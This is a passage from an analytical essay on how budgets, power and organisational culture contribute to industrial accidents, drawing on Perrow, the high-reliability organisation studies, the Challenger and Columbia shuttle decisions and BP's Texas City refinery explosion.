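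Delay made this worse, because years usually passed between specifying a system and delivering it, and the Navy moved its officers every two or three years, even those in design and procurement. These officers were in much the same position as the refinery manager who leaves before neglect becomes dangerous, although the Navy makes no profit and Perrow mentions no bonuses.

Perrow's worst example is a steam propulsion system that the Navy installed in about 100 ships, doubling the steam pressure from about 600 to 1,200 pounds per square inch. Leaks were almost impossible to see and could kill a sailor who walked past, so crews reportedly carried a stick with a long rag on the end and watched for the steam to cut the rag. Six people ran the system across four decks, with hundreds of gauges and even more valves. Some valves had the wrong labels, and a sailor might need a ladder and a flashlight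 to reach others. The crew communicated between decks mainly by loudspeaker, but the noise was so bad that they wore ear protection, and one of the six had to serve as a messenger. According to Perrow, no human-factors engineers had been involved in the design.

In five years the system had 37 serious boiler explosions, or about one every seven weeks. Nobody died and few people were seriously injured, so these were not major accidents. They still help to distinguish Perrow's theory from short-termism, because they happened during officers' own postings and officers did not need to look decades ahead to see the problem. The sailors who faced the danger had little say in what the Navy bought. Even after bad publicity and a critical report, an admiral only "recommended" that the designers of the next fleet consult the Navy's human-factors group, which could spare eight people for a programme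 worth several billion dollars.

A story from Boeing suggests how little status these engineers had even in a company that took them seriously. One of them complained that the knobs on a radio receiver for the new 767 were too hard to turn, and the designers rejected the complaint. They rejected it again after the engineer tested the knobs and reported that only the stronger half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn them. They gave way only after the engineer measured the knobs on three older Boeing aircraft and formally presented the figures. By then Boeing had ordered the equipment, and staff put the cost of the problem at about half a million dollars. Listening earlier would presumably have been cheaper, so the story is evidence of the engineers' low status but not of cost-cutting.

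Perrow thought the phrase "operator error" helped to keep things this way. Investigators might blame the operator because no equipment had broken, or because they assumed a sophisticated design must be safer than a simple one. Either way, the verdict protected the designers and the executives who had chosen the design. Perrow preferred the tennis term "forced errors", meaning mistakes that an opponent's good shot makes hard to avoid. The operators at Three Mile Island might have made such an error when they cut back the cooling water, since they had been trained to worry about a different danger and their instruments misled them about the real one.

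Perrow acknowledged that the evidence for his theory was thin. He called most of the argument about top management conjecture and knew of no systematic evidence or even good case studies. He concentrated on systems where designers seemed to have neglected the operators, and he heard several of his stories from people at Boeing and in the Navy. The boilers are better documented because the Navy's research centre had investigated them, but that investigation could not show why senior officers had tolerated them.

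### Ships and airliners

If Perrow was right, dangerous industries should be safer where the likely victims or the operators have some power. He thought aviation fitted this prediction. Passengers can choose another airline, and crashes bring publicity, independent investigations and lawsuits. A manufacturer therefore suffers for its mistakes, as McDonnell Douglas did when the DC-10's cargo door could appear safely closed and then blow open in flight. Boeing had a sizeable team of human-factors specialists working on the flight decks of the 757 and 767 from the start.

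Airline pilots also have high status and a strong union. Perrow notes that the Air Line Pilots Association had the money to investigate every accident that officials blamed on pilot error. He also cites the Air New Zealand DC-10 that flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica. The official investigation blamed the pilots, but a royal commission later blamed the airline. Operators in nuclear and chemical plants had poor pay, little formal training and low status, although an accident at some of these plants could kill many more people than an airliner crash.

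In his 1984 book, Perrow used merchant shipping as a contrasting case. He pointed out that the victims of accidents at sea are mostly low-status sailors with weak unions, while the victims of oil spills are scattered and anonymous. The industry had bought increasingly sophisticated navigation and collision-avoidance equipment, but this had not reduced accidents. American shipping responded with more automation, while European shipping began to design equipment for a whole bridge crew and trained junior officers to question doubtful decisions by their seniors.

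The contrast fits the theory, but tankers and airliners differ in more than power. Ships also face different weather, traffic and rules, and a shipowner may lose less business after a sinking than an airline loses after a crash. Commercial pressure may also favour safety, since passengers have power partly because, as Hopkins and Maslen noted, they can take their business elsewhere. Competition may push managers to spend on safety when customers can see the danger and share it, and to neglect safety otherwise.

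### Inside organisations with good records

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to run dangerous technologies with very few serious failures. They called these high-reliability organisations. They started with flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, and the electricity grid of Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility. The group later studied the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

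Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed two aircraft carriers through training and across the Pacific, and describe what they saw in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. Conditions on a carrier should make reliability hard to achieve. Aircraft take off and land on a short, moving deck among fuel and live weapons, and many of the crew are about twenty years old. Half of the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months.

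The crew caught mistakes by constantly checking one another. For example, cables stop each landing aircraft, and the crew must set each of four engines below deck to match the aircraft's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear out the aircraft's hook, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll into the sea. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship might listen in on the settings, and two other stations repeated them. From the recollections of experienced crew, the researchers estimated that serious uncorrected errors happened about once in a million settings.

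Rochlin and colleagues expected a strict military hierarchy, but found that it relaxed during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flights if they saw a danger, without asking anyone first. Sailors faced no penalty if they were wrong, and were often publicly congratulated if they were right. The boiler crews Perrow described served in the same navy, but their complaints seem to have had much less effect.

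This reliability was expensive. The crew trained constantly, and many learned several jobs so that they could take over in an emergency. Some units ran below capacity so that they could take on the work of a unit that failed, and a number of people in the combat centre were "just watching". Rochlin and colleagues warned that managers seeking efficiency would be tempted to cut this redundancy. In a 1991 article, La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that leaders in high-reliability organisations put both safety and performance first, and that everyone in the organisation agreed on these goals.

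Rochlin and colleagues also happened to observe the effects of a budget cut. One carrier lost two weeks of preparation to save money and had to finish training during a difficult exercise. The crew managed it, but the researchers report that the risks to people and equipment were "visibly higher" and that morale suffered. This evidence is unusual because most accounts of a damaging cut begin with a disaster and work backwards. But it comes from one ship, and "visibly higher" was the observers' judgement, not a count of incidents. The researchers also thought that the Navy's "can-do" attitude made people reluctant to admit they were not ready until the situation was already dangerous. If so, senior officers who cut a training budget might hear very little about the effect.

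### Objections to the field studies

The Berkeley group chose these organisations because they had good records, so it could not tell whether others with the same habits had failed. Perrow saw the reverse problem in accident investigations. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later look back at the project, Roberts also notes that the units the group studied belonged to larger organisations and did not necessarily represent them.

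Even the good safety record is open to question. Roberts suggested counting how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would pass this test, since one can imagine it failing at every moment. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over the same period, and they say that carrier landings have a relatively high rate for dangerous work. The one-in-a-million figure covers only one kind of error.

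The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged the Berkeley group more directly in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The blog essay *High reliability organizations* lists the conditions that Sagan drew from the group's work, including leaders who put safety first, redundancy, local authority to act, continuous training and learning from near misses. Sagan looked for these conditions in the American nuclear weapons forces, where they ought to have been easy to find because the forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to fear an accident. The records contained many near misses. For example, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could check whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack. In 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If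 it had hit the radar, it might have caused the kind of false alarm that the flights were meant to prevent.

Sagan also argued that units within an organisation pursue their own interests rather than a shared goal of safety. After an incident, they may hide what happened or blame an individual, so the organisation learns little. This supports Perrow's view of operator error, but not the idea that money is the main problem. The near misses in these forces are hard to attribute to leaders cutting costs to improve the year's results.

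Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Sagan's near misses could mean either that the country was very lucky or that its defences worked each time. More than sixty years had passed without an accidental nuclear detonation, but that does not settle which explanation is right. If the yearly chance of a detonation is constant, sixty years without one rules out only a chance above about 5% a year, at the 95% confidence level.

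Perrow replied to the Berkeley group that few organisations have the conditions that make such reliability possible. In articles from the 1990s he listed several, including long experience at full scale, good information about errors, firm control over staff, outside groups that keep watch, and elites close enough to the danger to be hurt by it. A Navy carrier has most of these conditions, but a chemical company may have few, and it would not gain the rest by copying the carrier's habits.

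Companies can also adopt the cheap parts of the research on high-reliability organisations and leave out the expensive ones. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned this research into five pieces of advice for managers, such as paying attention to weak signals and deferring to expertise. *High reliability organizations* observes that their list leaves out a senior safety executive who is independent of production, and a high priority for safety at the top of the company, where it has to compete with cost and profit. Silbey notes that studies of safety culture often measure the attitudes and behaviour of the workers with the least authority, so an organisation could do well on such measures while its executives kept cutting the maintenance budget.

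Leveson and colleagues think both sides got the engineering wrong. Perrow classified whole industries by complexity and coupling, but his classification does not match their accident records. He put aircraft among the systems most prone to normal accidents, although airliners rarely crash, and mining fairly low, although it has always been dangerous. He admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Roberto describes a related difficulty in Scott Snook's study of two American helicopters that American fighters shot down by mistake over northern Iraq in 1994. Snook could not decide whether the organisation was tightly or loosely coupled, and concluded that it moved between the two.

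Leveson and colleagues argue that the Berkeley group's cases do not refute Perrow, because the systems studied were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can usually delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. The designers of these systems had built in slack, as Perrow's theory would recommend.

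That leads to what seems to me the more important point for the argument about money.

Engineers can often choose a simpler design with more slack, but Leveson and colleagues note that such designs tend to be less efficient. Complexity therefore depends partly on cost. If a company leaves out a storage tank between two units to save money, and a fault later spreads from one unit to the other in seconds, the accident may both fit Perrow's definition of a normal accident and result from underspending years earlier.

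### Does shelter from the market explain the reliable cases?

The Navy and the air traffic controllers did not have to make a profit, and Pacific Gas & Electric was a regulated utility with few competitors. Perhaps their leaders could put safety first because they faced little market pressure. Dulac and colleagues similarly argue that safety was easy to put first in most of the organisations in the Berkeley studies because it was either their only goal or the main reason they existed. A carrier on a peacetime exercise can wait for better weather, but most companies have products to sell and deadlines to meet.

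This is partly right, but it understates the conflict on the carriers. Rochlin and colleagues report that each ship carried as many aircraft as it could, although fewer would have made the deck considerably less dangerous. The grounding of the carrier *Enterprise*, which Dulac and colleagues also cite as a sign of what combat stress can do, is a better example of production pressure in peacetime. The ship ran onto a rock off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues suggest that part of the cause was a demanding exercise that combined two normally separate ones.

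Shelter from competition also fails to separate the safer cases from the more dangerous ones:

| | Better record | Worse record |
|---|---|---|
| Little competition for customers | Carrier flight decks, air traffic control | Navy boilers, Three Mile Island |
| Strong competition for customers | Airlines | Merchant shipping |

The owner of Three Mile Island was also a regulated utility, and the Navy paid for both the boilers and the flight decks, so regulation and Navy funding don't explain well why some operations were safer than others. Perrow's theory explains the difference somewhat better. Naval pilots are officers, and airline passengers can complain, sue or fly with someone else, while boiler crews and merchant sailors had much less influence. But these are only a few cases, and anyone who already knows which ones went badly can probably find a powerful group in the others.

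The Navy offers the closest comparison, because it ran both the flight decks and the boilers, and its officers changed jobs every few years in both. Perrow thought the Navy's human-factors work on carrier landings was exemplary, while the boilers apparently had none. The two differed in status, and also in how soon a mistake had consequences. An officer who approved a bad boiler design would probably have moved on before a ship put to sea with it. On a flight deck, a wrong setting can destroy an aircraft at the next landing, with the people responsible still on board. One carrier captain told the researchers that a hundred things outside his control could go wrong and "wreck my career".

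## The Challenger launch: calculation or culture

The space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed on 28 January 1986 after its rubber seals failed. Seals of the same kind had been coming back damaged from flights for more than four years, and NASA's managers knew this but kept launching. They were either knowingly risking the crew's lives to keep to a schedule or had come to believe that the seals were safe. These explanations are very hard to tell apart after most accidents, but NASA recorded its launch decisions in unusual detail.

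### Four years of damaged seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters, and the contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments. The joints between the segments had to contain burning gas. A rubber gasket a quarter of an inch thick, called an O-ring, ran around each joint, with a second O-ring behind it as a backup, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center.

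The engineers expected no damage to the O-rings, but in 1981 they found some after a flight. According to Vaughan, they fixed what they took to be the cause, and the next flight had no damage. Over the following years they accepted more and more erosion, because their tests kept indicating that the second O-ring would hold if the first one failed.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, noted that since December 1982 NASA had officially listed the O-rings as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after engineers found erosion on a second O-ring, the booster project's manager at Marshall, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a "launch constraint" on later flights, but he waived it before each one.

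By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, which was weaker evidence of safety than it probably seemed at the time. If every flight carried the same risk, 24 successes would rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight, at the 95% confidence level.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January the forecast for the next morning was colder than for any previous launch, and Thiokol's engineers in Utah worried about how the cold would affect the rubber seals. They arranged a teleconference with Marshall, in Alabama, and the Kennedy Space Center, in Florida, and thirty-four people took part. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite anyone from NASA's safety staff.

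The launch schedule left Thiokol's engineers little time to prepare for the call. The ground crew would start filling the shuttle's external tank at 12:30 a.m., and draining it would be expensive, so the engineers set the call for 8:15 p.m. to get a decision before then. They divided the charts among themselves, and some wrote the final recommendation before they had seen their colleagues' analysis. They advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far, which had also had the worst O-ring damage.

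Marshall's managers noticed that some of Thiokol's own charts contradicted the 53°F limit. They saw that the limit would apply to every future launch and delay many of them. They challenged the engineers much more harshly than usual, and Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. An administrator who knew little about the technology took charge of this discussion. Four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers and without new data.

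When the group in Utah came back on the line, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. The engineers in Utah still objected, but people in Alabama and Florida did not know this, and the engineers did not know that many people there had agreed with them and had been getting ready to cancel the launch.

The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people on board died. Two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, later compared temperature with O-ring damage across all earlier launches and found a clear link. The engineers had the same data on the night of the teleconference, but none of them had made that comparison.

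### The case for a gamble

NASA had an obvious financial reason to hurry. As the Apollo moon programme was ending, NASA's administrators had persuaded Congress to pay for the shuttle by promising that it would largely support itself by carrying satellites and experiments for paying customers, so its income depended on how often it flew. The commission's report suggested that managers under this pressure had knowingly taken a dangerous risk and had broken NASA's rules by not passing the engineers' objections to their superiors. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette.

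Thiokol had its own reason to please NASA, its customer. In March 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Reassessment of Role* quoted a critic who thought Thiokol's managers had apparently considered profitability, the security of contracts and their own positions. But this was an outsider's inference, made a few weeks after the accident.

This is the amoral-calculator explanation. Vaughan takes the model from Robert Kagan and John Scholz (1984), who recognised that managers also break rules through incompetence or misunderstanding.

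It is unclear how common real amoral calculators are. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. The best-known example is a memo about the fuel system of the Pinto car, in which Ford valued a human life at $200,000 and judged a safer design too expensive. But the criminologist Frank Cullen, who studied the case, told Vaughan that Ford's managers may have thought of the memo as ordinary good business. If so, they calculated because it was normal in their culture, and the two explanations overlap.

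NASA's managers might have gambled on *Challenger* even though a disaster would wreck the schedule and their careers. The refinery manager in the earlier example would also suffer badly from an explosion, but cuts the safety programme anyway because an explosion is unlikely. To find out whether NASA's managers reasoned this way, a researcher has to look at what they knew and believed.

### Why Vaughan changed her mind

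Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts that she first accepted the commission's explanation. She wanted an example of misconduct by an organisation that did not seek profit, and the commission's list of broken rules seemed to provide one. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's written procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules in all three cases.

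Mulloy's waivers were among the actions Vaughan came to see differently. Commission members were angry because they took "waiving" a launch constraint to mean ignoring it. At NASA, a constraint required an extra review of a part before each flight, and a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done the review and approved an exception. Feynman had been astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the charts for the boosters, but Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. NASA had decided before the first launch that some risk would always remain in such an experimental vehicle, and it required engineers to judge whether that risk was acceptable.

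She then abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 onwards. She had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She also did her own interviews, but left the five most important NASA managers until 1992, when she knew enough to ask them questions that the commission had not. The commission had only three months and searched the documents by keyword. Of the 15 working engineers who took part in the teleconference, it called as witnesses the seven who had opposed the launch and none of those who had favoured it.

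This evidence led Vaughan to call the launch a mistake. For years, managers and engineers had agreed that the boosters were safe enough to fly. Even Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, had accepted the risk before that night. In 1985 he had written a memo warning of a "catastrophe", but Vaughan points out that this was NASA's official term for the effect of a failure in any of more than 700 parts. That may explain why the memo did not alarm managers. It is less convincing as an explanation of what Boisjoly meant. When he read her manuscript, he complained that she made the engineers sound like puppets.

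Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found most of Vaughan's argument persuasive but thought she relied too heavily on the fact that managers followed the rules. Following the rules does not prove that they were innocent, because a manager who was knowingly taking a chance would have every reason to get the right signatures.

People's expectations before the launch are better evidence. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the O-rings but not a disaster. If most of the people who opposed the launch did not expect to lose the shuttle, the managers who overruled them probably didn't either. NASA was also willing to delay launches. It had already postponed this one three times and the previous shuttle flight seven times, and the booster engineers had once held up a launch for two months. None of this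 shows that the managers judged the risk sensibly, since someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster doesn't expect one but would still be badly wrong to launch.

### How the damage became normal

The O-rings are Vaughan's original example of the normalisation of deviance. At first, the norm was no damage. When engineers found damage, they treated it as a possible danger, analysed it, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and recommended flying. Once the next shuttle returned safely, that amount of damage became the standard for judging the next case.

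The damage would have been more alarming if it had come all at once. Most flights had none, and when it did occur, the engineers could usually point to a local cause. A fix followed by several clean flights suggested they had solved the problem. When damage later became frequent, they saw it as routine.

As the standard slipped, the engineers could have halted flights until they understood the joint. Vaughan attributes their failure to do so to what she calls the culture of production, a set of shared beliefs that made compromises between cost, schedule and safety seem a normal part of the job. Both managers and engineers held these beliefs, the engineers partly because their training had prepared them for workplaces with tight budgets and deadlines. NASA would stop flights for a clear danger, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but not for a long investigation of a problem the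 shuttle seemed able to withstand.

A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost an expensive piece of equipment. Erosion of the O-rings, he said, "didn't have serious economic consequences". He seems to have given most of his attention to the failures that were already costing money, rather than weighing lives against dollars. BP's managers similarly watched the injury rates that counted towards their bonuses.

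The last part of Vaughan's theory, structural secrecy, is that the way an organisation is set up can hide how serious a problem is from the people who might intervene, even if nobody is trying to hide it. Before each launch, NASA held a review in four stages. At the lowest stage, engineers argued for whole days over thick packs of charts. By the top stage, the material on the boosters had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and it no longer included the engineers' doubts.

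Vaughan says that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage and that nobody concealed it. The commission was more suspicious. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), it found that Jesse Moore, the senior official who headed the final review, did not know that Mulloy had imposed and waived launch constraints. The constraints were also missing from several inches of review paperwork. Structural secrecy could explain this, but so could a manager who preferred not to draw attention to the problem.

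### Perrow's objection

Perrow thought Vaughan had made the launch sound too innocent. His wider theory was that powerful people have little reason to pay for the safety of others. He made the criticism in an afterword to the 1999 edition of his book, which the reading notes *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022) reproduce in part. "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power," he wrote. He thought Vaughan ignored accounts of waste and corruption at NASA and played down the force managers used to get their way. In his version, the engineers pounded tables and raised their voices, and were told to take off their engineering hats and put on their managerial ones.

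Perrow is right that managers overruled the engineers. Vaughan's own account describes Marshall's harsh questioning and the decision that four managers made alone. But managers can overrule engineers and still sincerely think a launch is safe, so this does not show that they knew they were gambling. Still, if the engineers had had the final say on the night before the launch, *Challenger* would probably have stayed on the ground, whatever the culture had taught them to accept before.

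Vaughan also takes power into account. She blames Congress, the White House and NASA's top officials for the bargain that made the shuttle depend on frequent flights, and she says the story of calculating middle managers drew attention away from them. She and Perrow disagree partly about when power mattered. Vaughan sees it mainly in budget decisions made years earlier, while Perrow also sees it in the teleconference.

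Perrow's suspicion is hardest to rule out at Thiokol. Financial calculation is most plausible there, because Thiokol was the only party to the decision with a profit to protect, and the evidence is also weakest. Meiksins notes that Vaughan seems to have had limited access to events inside the company, so its staff may have been more worried about the O-rings than they appear in the documents. He adds that Thiokol appears to have voiced its concern only when NASA asked, and then made a recommendation that was extremely unusual for a contractor. He suggests that the unequal relationship between NASA and Thiokol may have affected the decision.

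Silbey objects more generally to "safety culture" as an explanation for accidents. References to the phrase in popular and academic writing more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, mostly in engineering and management. From the nineteenth century onwards, insurance, regulation and workers' compensation had spread the costs of industrial accidents across society and given companies and insurers reasons to prevent them. Silbey thinks talk of safety culture had a political use as governments dismantled parts of that system. It shifted responsibility back to individuals and suggested that companies could keep running dangerous and profitable technologies if their staff had the right attitudes.

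This criticism does not fit Vaughan well, and Silbey counts her among the sociologists who take a more sceptical view of safety culture. Vaughan traced the technicians' beliefs to other people's decisions about money, and did not find that the technicians had a careless attitude. But an organisation could easily use the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in a training course without changing its launch schedule.

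### The missing safety staff

The clearest sign of underspending at NASA is the cut in staff who checked for problems. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, report that Marshall's quality-control staff fell from 615 to 88, a drop of 86%, but do not say over what period. The commission also found that NASA had reduced its safety workforce while increasing the number of flights.

The figure probably exaggerates the loss. Vaughan explains in *System Effects*, a chapter comparing the two shuttle accidents, that NASA had moved much of this work to contractors to save money, so some of the checking presumably continued there. But a contractor may be slower to report a fault in its own product, and the NASA experts who now supervised contractors from a desk gradually became less familiar with the hardware.

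It is also uncertain whether more staff would have saved *Challenger*. Quality inspectors mainly check that a part matches its design, and here the design itself was at fault, so even hundreds more inspectors might only have confirmed that every O-ring was the right size. But the commission criticised NASA's safety organisation for not analysing trends adequately, and one such analysis, comparing temperature with O-ring damage, might have stopped the launch. A safety office with enough people, and enough independence to choose its own questions, might have made that comparison in 1985.

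### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, with its crew. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external tank and hit the wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights. NASA had replaced the damaged tiles each time and come to treat the problem as maintenance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) set out to explain why NASA had kept flying with a known problem and why its managers had decided that the strike was harmless despite their engineers' concerns. Sally Ride, a former astronaut who served on the inquiries into both accidents, said there were "echoes" of *Challenger*.

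While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked several times for satellite photographs of the wing. The mission's manager turned down some requests because they had not come through the proper channels, and others because the photographs would take time and delay the next launch, and she thought nothing could be done about any damage anyway. A few days after the accident, the head of the shuttle programme, Ron Dittemore, showed reporters a piece of foam about the size of the one that had hit the wing and said that it was probably not the cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. He may have been defending himself, or he may really have stopped thinking of foam as dangerous.

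This is only a partial test of Vaughan's theory. The board reached conclusions much like hers, but she worked for the board and lists herself as the author of the report chapter that makes the comparison. An investigator who had never read her book might have described the same events differently.

The loss of *Columbia* 17 years later counts against the idea that a few reckless individuals caused the *Challenger* accident. The managers responsible for *Challenger* had been reassigned or had retired early, and different people made a similar mistake. But the second accident does not help to distinguish between culture and incentives as the cause. A new manager inherits both the old beliefs about what is normal and the old launch schedule, so both explanations predict that the pattern will return.

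NASA had changed some of the incentives, but not enough. The commission had asked for an independent safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA set up the office at its headquarters but did not give it that authority. The safety offices at its centres still got their funds from the programmes they were supposed to check, so a safety officer who stopped a launch would have been disrupting a programme that funded their office.

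### Pressure without shareholders

The near-term result that mattered at NASA was the number of flights, which determined the whole agency's income. Neither Vaughan's account nor Perrow's objection to it depends on a manager earning more money by launching on time. The case therefore supports the claim that rewards depended on near-term results, but the rewards went to the organisation rather than to the individuals who made the decisions. It also gives some support to the claim that such rewards lead to neglect of prevention. Pressure for frequent flights affected what managers and engineers accepted as a good enough reason to stop, and they repeatedly put off permanently repairing the joint.

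It is less clear that NASA spent too little money on the joint. Vaughan has written that the schedule, not the budget, was the obstacle to redesigning the hardware, but also that scarce resources went to problems that seemed more serious. The engineers probably lacked time more than anything else. They needed to ground the shuttle for long enough to find out why the joints behaved as they did, and NASA had promised Congress too many flights for that. A study of safety budgets alone would miss this kind of shortfall in accident prevention.

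The pattern does not require pressure from investors, since NASA had no shareholders. *Challenger* alone would not quite establish this, because the final reversal came from a private contractor, but in *Columbia*'s case NASA's own managers turned the engineers away. A company that left the stock market would escape the pressure in Stein's model, but its engineers could still be in much the same position as NASA's if its funding depended on how much it produced that year.

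## Accident investigations that traced the budget decisions

NASA's engineers mostly lacked time. At BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded on 23 March 2005, money was short too, and the investigators could read the budgets, emails and bonus schemes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews for *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), better known as the Baker Panel, studied all five of BP's American refineries, but under its charter, it could not blame anyone for the accident.

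### The explosion at Texas City

Operators were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control room display showed about 8 feet, and a separate high-level alarm had failed.

The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened three relief valves. The valves led to a drum with a 113-foot stack open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated as it fell and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosions and fires cost more than $1.5 billion. All 15 people who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

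### From the budget to the equipment

The open stack is the clearest link between budget decisions and the explosion. A safer system would have sent the vapour to a flare, which burns it off. The drum's design dated from the 1950s, and the refinery's safety standard required replacing the drum whenever the unit had a major modification. In 1993 Amoco, which owned the refinery until merging with BP, decided not to fund a $400 million project that would have removed all such stacks. In 2002 engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make it big enough to serve this one too. Using the smaller pipe saved $150,000, and a manager told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". Connecting the unit would presumably have cost more, since the $150,000 was only the difference in pipe size.

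BP also cut control-room staffing and operator training. In 1999 it merged two operators' jobs into one, and by 2005 a single operator was watching three units. The operator on duty that day had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. Between 1998 and 2004 BP halved the training budget for Texas City and its neighbouring plants, from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and cut the training staff from 28 to eight. The training department had asked for simulators on which operators could practise emergencies, but managers objected to the cost. Managers also knew before the restart that several instruments on the tower were faulty but did not have them repaired.

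A flare would have made the Texas City accident less likely, but might not have prevented it. In 1994 operators at a Texaco refinery in Wales overfilled a tower that had a flare system, and a pipe in that system broke and caused an explosion. There were also cheaper ways to prevent the deaths at Texas City. BP's rules required a safety review before the restart, which would have cleared non-essential people from the area, but nobody did one. Moving the trailers would also have cost little. Underfunding therefore explains the release of liquid better than it explains why the 15 people who died were so close to it.

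### What the managers were afraid of

Amoco had been cutting costs at the Texas City refinery for years before BP took over. Between 1992 and 1999, the refinery's fixed costs fell by 52% and its maintenance spending by 41%. Part of the fall came in 1999, when BP's chief executive set a target of cutting costs by 25% and the refinery cut them by about 23% that year.

In 2002, the new site director of the BP refinery thought it was "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which found more than 80 hydrocarbon leaks in two years and raised the possibility of a major accident. A follow-up study attributed the refinery's condition to a decade of maintenance cuts. That October, an executive wrote that BP's refining business was in financial "crisis mode", and the company told its refineries to curb spending.

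In March 2004 a furnace pipe burst at a BP refinery and caused a $30 million fire. An inspector had recommended examining the pipe the year before, but nobody had done so. Later in 2004 BP asked for another 25% cut to the refinery's 2005 budget. The refinery's manager argued that this was too much and got less than half of the cut restored, although the refinery had just made over $1 billion, its highest profit ever.

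In January 2005 consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". They added that managers found it more acceptable to save money on equipment upkeep because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch". This account, written before the explosion, closely matches the model of the refinery manager who leaves before neglect becomes dangerous, although the consultants relied partly on employees' views of managers' motives. On 15 March, eight days before the explosion, the site's own safety plan included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

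Many managers seem to have expected deaths from rule-breaking rather than from process failures, so this evidence may not prove that they knowingly gambled. Three workers had died in 2004, and the refinery responded by campaigning for people to follow rules and disciplining those who didn't. Staff recorded 48,000 observations of one another's behaviour that year, few of which concerned process safety. Senior executives considered stepping in but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. Some people did see the real danger, including the site's safety manager, who wrote in February that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening".

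The closest thing to an explicit trade-off is a strategy that the refinery's managers presented to BP's head of refining and marketing in July 2004. They proposed relying on people and procedures rather than new hardware, and acknowledged that this would save capital but leave a "shrinking margin for human error". They therefore weighed money against risk, but the risks they named were breaches of regulations and higher operating expenses, not deaths.

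The federal workplace safety agency had given BP's managers little reason to worry about breaking safety rules. At least ten people died at the site in the twenty years before the explosion, and over that period the agency collected $77,860 in penalties, about half of what BP saved on the flare pipe. After the explosion, the agency fined BP $21 million.

BP's own inquiry instead stressed that staff had not followed procedures, according to the trade magazine EHS Today (2005). BP dismissed three hourly workers and three junior supervisors. When the federal investigators blamed budget cuts, a BP spokesman told the magazine that the company's inquiry had not found funding to be a root cause. Perrow would have recognised BP's explanation as "operator error". The Baker Panel, more cautious than the federal investigators, did not have enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately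 withheld money from safety projects, but it thought the company had not always provided enough.

### Did BP spend too little?

BP's managers set a goal of cutting maintenance at the Texas City refinery by 25% after figures from Solomon Associates, a consulting firm that compares refinery costs, showed that it spent more on maintenance than similar plants. But the same firm ranked the refinery 79th out of 82 in the country for the share of time its equipment was fit to run. The cost comparison was misleading because a worn-out plant may need to spend far more than the average just to stop getting worse.

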